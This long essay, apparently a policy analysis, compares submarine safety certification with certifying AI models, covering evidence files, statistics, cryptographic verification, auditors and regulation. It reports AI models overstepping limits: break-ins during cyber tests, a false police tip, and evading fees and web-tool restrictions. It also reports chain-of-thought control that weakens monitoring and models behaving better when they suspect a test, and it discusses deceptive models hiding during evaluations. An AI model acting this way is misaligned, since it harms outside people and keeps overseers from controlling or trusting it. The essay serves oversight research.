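The claim covers the whole service, because customers never use the model by itself. The developer starts every conversation with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, and filters screen requests and answers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a claim about refusals could be true of Fable and false of Mythos.

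The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. An auditor can therefore compare the hash of the model now in service with the hash of the model the developer tested to tell whether they are the same.

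The same method works for the system prompt, the filters and the list of permitted tools. It should also cover settings such as the score at which a filter blocks an answer, because a filter set to block almost nothing can have the same weights as a strict one. If the service sends some conversations to a smaller model at busy times, that model belongs inside the boundary too.

Results from other tests may not fit this boundary. In the cybersecurity tests that led to Claude's four break-ins, Anthropic ran its models without the cyber safeguards that its released products have, as is standard for such tests. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the transcripts couldn't support a claim about what customers get.

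### Fixing the pass mark

A service that gives usable help exactly once in 200 requests would produce about 15 harmful answers in 3,000. With a pass mark of 15, it would pass more than half the time. The chance of seeing *k* or fewer harmful answers is roughly

*P* = *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^*k*/*k*!),

where *m* is the number expected. With *m* = 15, the chance of 8 or fewer is 3.7 percent, and the chance of 9 or fewer is 7 percent. If the developer wants a service at the limit to pass less than 5 percent of the time, the mark has to be 8.

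But that assumes the grader catches every harmful answer. At ten minutes each, reading 3,000 answers would take a chemist 500 hours, so the developer uses another AI model to grade them. To measure how often the grader misses harmful answers, chemists mix in 100 that they know to be harmful, and the grader catches 80. At that rate, it would flag only about 12 of the 15 harmful answers from a service at the limit, which lowers the mark to 6. The 80 percent rate is also an estimate. By Wilson's formula, the true rate could be as low as 71 percent, and allowing for that lowers the mark to 5. Chemists read every answer the grader flags, so false alarms take up their time but don't affect the count.

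Some good services will fail with a pass mark this strict. A service that gives usable help once in 500 requests would fail about a third of the time, and one that does so once in 1,000 would fail 4 percent of the time. A developer that wants better odds can pay for a larger test, as long as it decides to do so before seeing the results.

The choice of requests matters as much as the number. If the writers produced 3,000 requests by rewording each of 30 ideas a hundred times, the test might provide little more evidence than 30 requests would, because the service would probably treat all rewordings of an idea alike. The file therefore needs an account of how the writers produced the set.

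### Recording the run

The description of a test can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic's testers told Claude it had no internet access. To check for this, the test machine can try to contact an outside address before and after the run and save the result, which would serve much the same purpose as a pressure gauge's calibration record. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests for similar faults. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

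Nobody can recheck the score without the transcripts. If chemists later decide that the grading rule was too lenient, they can apply a stricter one to the saved answers. The developer has to keep the harmful answers under tight control because they contain information the service is supposed to withhold.

The file should list every run, including any the developer abandoned. A service at the limit has up to a 5 percent chance of passing one test. If its developer could try ten times with fresh requests and file only the best result, the chance would be about 40 percent.

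Each person signs for what they saw, as in a shipyard. The engineer who started the run knows which version of the service it reached, and the chemist knows how the graders handled doubtful answers.

The outside laboratory's 600 requests are too few to confirm the claim by themselves, because the laboratory would find one harmful answer or none about 31 percent of the time even if the service were at the limit. But they would probably be enough to expose an invented result. If the service really gave usable help once in 20 requests, a laboratory with an equally good grader would expect to find about 24 harmful answers and would almost never find just one.

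Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The expiry date covers changes outside the company, such as people sharing new ways to trick the filters. Setting it at three months is a guess, but after a few small monthly tests the developer would know how quickly refusals weaken and could set a better date.

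### When the service changes

The Navy reopens a certified joint's records whenever somebody disturbs the joint. A developer could apply the same rule to updates, as in this example for the imaginary service.

| Change | Records to reopen | Records that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Weights, answers, grader's error rate, second run | Claim, request set |
| New system prompt | Prompt, answers, second run | Weights, filters, request set |
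| New tool | Claim, boundary, request set, answers, second run | Weights |
| New filter or blocking score | Filter, final result, second run | The model's answers before filtering |
| New grader | Error rate, pass mark, grades | All transcripts |

After a model is fine-tuned, much of the evidence in its file has to be checked again, because nobody can tell from the new weights which of its answers will change. Even training on harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

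A new tool can change what the claim means. For example, once the service can search the web, it might refuse to write out a recipe but still link to one. The developer has to decide whether the link counts as usable help, then write requests that test for it.

If the developer stored the model's unfiltered answers, a new filter is the easiest change to check, because the developer can run it over those answers in minutes. Someone still has to confirm that the filter is running in the live service, since a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers can go unnoticed for months.

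Undocumented changes should be easier to catch in an AI model than on a submarine. Software can hash every listed part each hour and compare the result with the hash on file, whereas the Navy has no instrument that detects a loosened bolt. This check doesn't cover parts that nobody thought to list.

Small updates can add up. Suppose the service starts by giving usable help in 0.1 percent of cases, and each of ten edits to the system prompt adds 0.05 percentage points. No single edit looks important, but together they raise the rate to 0.6 percent, above the service's limit of 0.5 percent. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the version that passed the full test.

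The rule also needs a temporary exception for emergencies. If people discover a trick that defeats a filter, waiting for a full retest before replacing the filter would let them keep using the trick. The developer could instead install the new filter at once and finish the retest within a few days.

### Logs, signing and secure hardware

Most of this file depends on trusting the developer's staff. Several techniques reduce that dependence, though some are much closer to practical use than others.

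In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, which breaks the link to the next. If the developer publishes the latest hash every day, it can't quietly rewrite last month's results. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to check websites' certificates. The log doesn't prove that an entry was true when somebody made it, and it can't reveal a test that nobody entered. Having the testing software open an entry before each run would help with omissions.

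Model signing is also ready to use. The developer signs the hash of the weights with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the key holder approved that file, but not that customers are getting answers from it.

A reproducible evaluation lets someone else repeat the test with the same weights, requests and settings. The answers may not match word for word, because models usually pick among likely words at random. Fixing the random choices removes most of the variation, but rounding differences between machines can still change a word. *DiFR* (2025) covers how to check a model's answers despite these differences. For the imaginary file, the laboratory can just compare failure rates. Repeating a test confirms that the developer reported the result correctly, but not that the test was a good one.

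Secure hardware could let an auditor test a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of what software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the auditing code into such an environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public registry. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions because they are hidden from it. Users can later check that the model they are using passed.

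The grader would have to run there too, or someone could attach a false grade to a genuine answer. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

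### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the certified model while keeping the weights private. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far longer. *DiFR* reports that a system called zkLLM, running on a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), needed 986 seconds to commit to the data (fix it so that nobody can change it later). Proving one pass through the model took another 803 seconds. A model normally makes one pass for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of commitments and more than 18 days of proving.

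At that speed, proving the chemical weapons file is impractical. One machine would need more than seven years to prove its 3,000 answers, even if each were a refusal of only 100 tokens and the commitments took no time.

This may be too pessimistic. A model can process a finished text in one pass, so if a single proof could cover a whole answer, proving 3,000 answers would take about 28 days. A developer may also be able to reuse some commitments. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, the developer commits to the released weights once and relies on that commitment in later audits. However, the published timings for that system are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, and the work ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared the machine. The largest model in those estimates had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely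 to have.

Checking only part of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the values inside the network, then reveals those along one path through it. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The partial proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and one check could miss a change elsewhere in the network.

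Specialized chips may speed up full proofs too, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* warns that speeding up one step does not necessarily speed up the whole process. For example, if a chip makes a step that takes half the total time ten times faster, the total falls by only 45 percent.

Even an instant proof would certify only the computation, not the safety of the output. The proof would still be valid if the model had given someone a recipe for nerve gas.

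### The false tip in Philadelphia

The file becomes void if someone finds a way around the filters, but this rule helps only if the developer learns of the bypass. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) shows that an incident can take a long time to discover.

The report describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

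In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A software-enforced list of permitted actions could have let the model fill in a form but not send it.

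Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline like the Navy's 24 hours would have shortened the delay by about eight days, but eliminating the rest would have required someone to look at the transcript sooner.

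Anthropic found most of the cases in a review that began in July, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). The review reasonably started with cybersecurity tests, which had produced the break-ins, and only later reached tests in which Claude was allowed to use the web. In late August, Anthropic had also described a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Software that does this in real time should find problems sooner than a review of old transcripts, but it may miss cases like Haiku's, in which the model had permission to use the web and so wasn't escaping.

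Rijo points out that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed, or how often the behavior occurred. One false tip in a thousand tasks would be far more worrying than one in ten million. The review was unfinished, so a final rate would have been premature, but Anthropic could have reported how much it had searched so far, as it did in September. There is outside evidence for at least the Philadelphia case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, and that it had gone to spam and never reached them.

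Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that new monitoring software worked reliably. This resembles restricting a submarine's depth until engineers understand a defect. The company said the software had blocked every case in the report, but that is weak evidence if the software's designers already knew about those cases. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Under the imaginary service's rules, any model with new weights would need a new set of answers.

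An incident entry in an evidence file should give the model version, the number of transcripts searched, the claims now in doubt, and the dates when the event occurred, was discovered and was reported.

### Cost and box-ticking

Storage is cheap, since 3,000 short transcripts would fit easily on a phone. The experts' time costs more. If chemists spend five minutes on each of the 3,000 requests, and two of them each spend ten minutes per answer on 400 answers to check the grader, the work takes about 383 hours, or $57,000 at $150 an hour. Fifty such files would cost about $2.9 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

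Updates could cost much more. If the service changed every week and the chemists had to check another 400 answers for every claim after each change, each update would cost about $20,000 per claim, or $52 million a year for fifty claims. A developer would then have good reason to make fewer changes, or to understate their size to avoid the check. Running a short automatic test after each minor update and the full check every few months would cost far less and still catch a large drop in refusals.

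Delay may bother developers more than the money. A competitor that skips the tests can release its model weeks earlier.

The file could also turn into paperwork that nobody reads. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 criticism of safety cases as "shelf-ware". They also object to a proposal for turning AI safety arguments into hard standards, because standards are rigid and a safety case should change with the system. Some parts of an evidence file have to be fixed in advance, or the developer could change the pass mark after seeing the result. But the file supports only one claim, and a broader safety argument can cite it and still change.

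Reusing a request set also lets a developer tune its filters to that set. After a year of adjustments, the filters may block the requests in the set but miss similar ones outside it. The auditor can guard against this by keeping some requests secret and replacing the rest regularly.

A developer might also produce 200 perfect files for claims that are easy to test and none about the most dangerous thing its model can do. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mistake, called an abstraction error, in which people test one component and draw conclusions about the whole system or company. They want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's chosen approach. An auditor of the chat service could then ask why the list has only 40 chemical weapons and who left out the others.

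## Who could certify an AI model?

An auditor who asks why a chat service's file covers only 40 chemical weapons needs the authority to make the developer answer. The Navy gives this authority to people who do not report to the program manager. An AI company has an equivalent of the program manager, someone whose job is to get a model released on time, but it is less clear who could fill the Navy's other two roles.

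An AI counterpart to the Navy's technical authority would set the capability thresholds and approve exceptions to them. Developers mostly do this themselves. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". A chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety, so the policy combined roles that the Navy keeps separate.

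OpenAI has something closer to a separate safety office. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But a part-time committee can't read thousands of transcripts, so it needs someone it trusts to check the evidence first.

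Refusing a model's release may also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's systems from attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The Navy certifies a submarine before its sea trials, and an AI company might likewise need permission before its own staff use a new model in their work.

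### Four levels of assurance

Outside auditors could check the evidence, but the value of their approval depends on what they can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. The dates for these levels are their estimates from January 2026, and the last two assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level and length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss | Possible from |
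|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | There are no glaring problems in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2: months or more | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs, release decisions, staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
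| 3: several years | Every model, the training data, and internal messages about safety | There have been no large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: continuous | Everything, including the chips, with inspections at short notice | The company complies even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the most rigorous auditing practiced at the time, though an auditor at this level still largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. Among the first level 1 audits, the paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's October 2025 sabotage report, for which METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In December 2025, most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would.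 Companies chose whether to take part, negotiated confidential contracts with each evaluator, and often updated their systems without letting anyone repeat the assessment.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the checklists and records behind a release, and confirms that the model in service is the one the company tested. The Navy shifted to direct evidence in roughly this way after 1963. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

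Level 3 isn't feasible yet because it requires a reliable account of how a company uses all its chips, with cryptographic evidence of what it trained on them. Full cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for the largest models. Auditors would also need software that detects undisclosed training and much better methods for interpreting a model's internals. For level 4, several teams with no shared dependencies would check one another's work and destroy samples of the chips to look for tampering.

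The Navy's audits missed Elaine Thomas's false steel tests for decades, so they would not qualify for level 4. Rejecting every AI certificate below level 4 would therefore be unreasonable, but a level 2 certificate should state that the auditor assumed the company was not lying.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations, followed in November.

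| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
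| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internals | Faults that arise during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one very large training run | Bad behavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

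Anthropic's arrangement is broader. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports. Transluce describes its access at OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so that readers can tell whether it looked and found no problem or was not allowed to look.

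The rules about talking to staff are more restrictive. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators are credible and their work is valuable, but the program does not meet Altman's promise.

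In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the organizations seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they may know which tests nobody ran. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

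*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that a criminal could use, but less so for a badly designed test, because customers may be relying on the result in the meantime.

### A conclusion without its evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and was allowed to describe which important evidence was missing.

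On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

The Navy keeps many submarine records secret too, but the official who decides whether a boat may dive can ask to see them. METR has seen Anthropic's evidence but can't block a release. The committee has been refused that evidence, so it has to rely on METR's judgment. Secrecy would matter less if the people who saw the evidence could also act on it.

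The two companies' evaluators can still embarrass or persuade a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. METR reached these conclusions in November, when the models were almost four months old. OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own AI systems after an outside review found it incomplete.

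Persuasion may not work when a release is worth billions of dollars. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) is harsher, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The two have similar access, but embedded evaluators lack the power of bank supervisors, who report to a government agency.

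### What governments can block

The European Commission can act against a developer that disagrees with it. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

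But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene, using its own evaluations and the documents developers must provide. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, a missing record is enough to keep a submarine in port.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission may have no power until testing is over, and these incidents happened during testing.

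The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, but the government has already blocked some. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not create a license. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that developers now need permission in practice.

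It is unclear what developers have to prove. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers that don't know the standard can't assemble evidence that they meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials withheld permission because of a dangerous test result or for another reason.

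Three major proposals in Congress would put this power into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to SUBSAFE because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator might have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long delay, given that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

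### Choosing a certifier

A company's own safety staff know its models best and can see nearly everything. But the company pays them, and the executive they need to refuse may decide whether they are promoted. The Navy's certifiers work for the Navy, so internal authority can work, but only if someone outside the product team protects it. An AI company could have its safety office report to the board and publish every exception the board approves.

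Private auditors can be more independent, though not completely. METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, as Gyges points out, and that it shares a building with some of them. Even an unpaid auditor may soften a report, because its access for the next assessment usually depends on the company's goodwill.

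Other evaluators have more obvious conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, although he welcomes the research. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose money if a finding discouraged its customers.

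Audits should be affordable. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit perhaps $1 million or more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for about 400 audits at $1 million each. The announcement also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

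Expertise is scarcer. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, while the Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 to check Air Force launches. Governments draw on the same small group. METR advises the European Union's AI Office under contract and receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. A new government certifier would probably have to hire from METR, similar organizations or the companies it would check.

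Governments have the best claim to the power to refuse certification, because a developer can't dismiss them. But they can be poor judges of safety. A government that wants a model for its own military or fears falling behind a rival country may approve it too easily, as the Navy did when it sent the Scorpion to sea without its inspections. A government could also block a safe model for political reasons.

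It therefore makes sense to divide the work between a government body, which could set the requirements and decide whether a model may be used, and accredited private auditors, who would examine the evidence. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government body could assign the auditors so that no company chose its own. Brundage and colleagues make a partly similar proposal for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and at level 3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay. If the government body approves a model against an auditor's advice, it should have to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed.

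The requirements would still be hard to write. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. A regulator could begin with narrower claims that developers can already test against a fixed pass mark, such as how often a chat service gives usable help with listed chemical weapons. For misalignment, the regulator would have to rely on experts' judgment and require them to record their reasons.

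## Where does the comparison between submarines and AI break down?

A regulator could make experts record why they think a model's misalignment risk is low, but those experts would still know much less about the model than a Navy engineer knows about a pipe. Better access and more staff would narrow the gap, but some of it comes from differences between submarines and AI models that better records can't remove.

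### Steel and trained weights

A mill's record of a pipe's alloy and heat treatment lets an engineer predict roughly how much pressure the pipe will bear, because metallurgists have tested that alloy many times and know how it fails. No accepted theory links a model's training record to its behavior, so even if a developer recorded every document and setting used in training, nobody could work out from that record whether the model would delete a customer's files.

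OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. The company's monitoring software checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control what it writes there much better than earlier models, which makes the monitoring less trustworthy. The ability grew during training. OpenAI presumably has the whole training record and was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the chain of thought, but it was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

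*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) divides confidence in a system into four claims: the requirements match what the customer wants, the assumptions about the world are correct, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the finished system satisfies the specification. An inspector can check the last claim for a pipe by measuring the pipe against its drawing. OpenAI and Anthropic have written documents describing how their models should behave, but nobody can check billions of weights against a paragraph of English, so the companies have to test samples of the models' behavior.

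Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may eventually help. By 2026 researchers could detect some internal states and relate them to behavior. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. In an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with being tested. The model then became slightly more likely to deceive people and to help with misuse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and then saw its behavior change.

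These methods can find a state that researchers are looking for, but they can't rule out dangerous states that nobody thought to look for. Their accuracy is also hard to check. A yard can cut open a brazed joint to see whether the ultrasound reading was right, but interpretability researchers can do something similar only with models they have trained to have a known flaw.

The lack of a theory may matter less if AI developers can find regularities that hold from one model to the next. Shipbuilders used steel long before anyone could explain its strength in terms of atoms, because each batch of an alloy behaved much like the last. But for now each AI model is more like a new alloy than a new batch, since Astra could control its chain of thought in a way its predecessor could not.

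### Models that recognize tests

Steel breaks at the same load in a laboratory as at sea, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, and recent models often recognize tests.

| Model | What testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Audit transcripts with internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Runs of Apollo Research's tests in which the model wrote that it was in a test | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
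| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Simulated coding tasks in which the model showed such awareness in its reasoning | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Audit transcripts with internal signs that suspecting a test affected a choice | 43% |

The figures measure different things, so they can't show which company's models recognize tests most often. For Mythos 5.2, cheema explains, an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal signs were connected to something the model did. The shares for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might be careless because it thinks nothing is real.

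Testers who read only what a model writes will miss most of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that in 6.5 percent of conversation turns, only the internal signs showed awareness of a test. The model mentioned a test in another 1.1 percent. So about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness had no written trace of it. A further 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous.

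peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on behavior directly. The experiment gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. The work took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, running more tests won't solve the problem. A tester who ran the version with the added sentence 10,000 times would get a precise estimate of 7 percent for a model that cheats five times as often without it.

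In the worst case, a developer has unknowingly trained a misaligned model that is good at hiding it. The model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and the developer publishes a system card that looks much like the card for an honest model. How far good results should reassure a reader depends on how often a deceptive model would get them too. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before × *P*(pass if deceptive) / *P*(pass if honest).

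Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent suspicion that the model is deceptive, and an honest model would pass the tests 99 percent of the time. A pass reduces the suspicion to about 1 percent if a deceptive model would pass 20 percent of the time, but only to 4.8 percent if a deceptive model would pass 95 percent of the time. Apollo Research similarly concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognized a test and Apollo had only three days.

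There are reasons to be less worried. A deceptive model would have to develop this skill during training, and developers also test early versions, so a less capable version would probably slip up at some point. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behavior. That finding predates Fable 5.2 and may not apply to it.

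Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Even without the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion of a test, Astra had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. This is much better evidence than an artificial puzzle provides, but it can't rule out suspicions that the model never wrote down.

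Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In Claude's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the testers had told it that it was in a simulation, but the systems were real. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. A certifier therefore needs to know how a model behaves both when it suspects a test and when it wrongly thinks it is in one.

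### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Even if a model never recognized a test, testers could miss its rare failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives, for small values of *p*,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need three billion clean runs.

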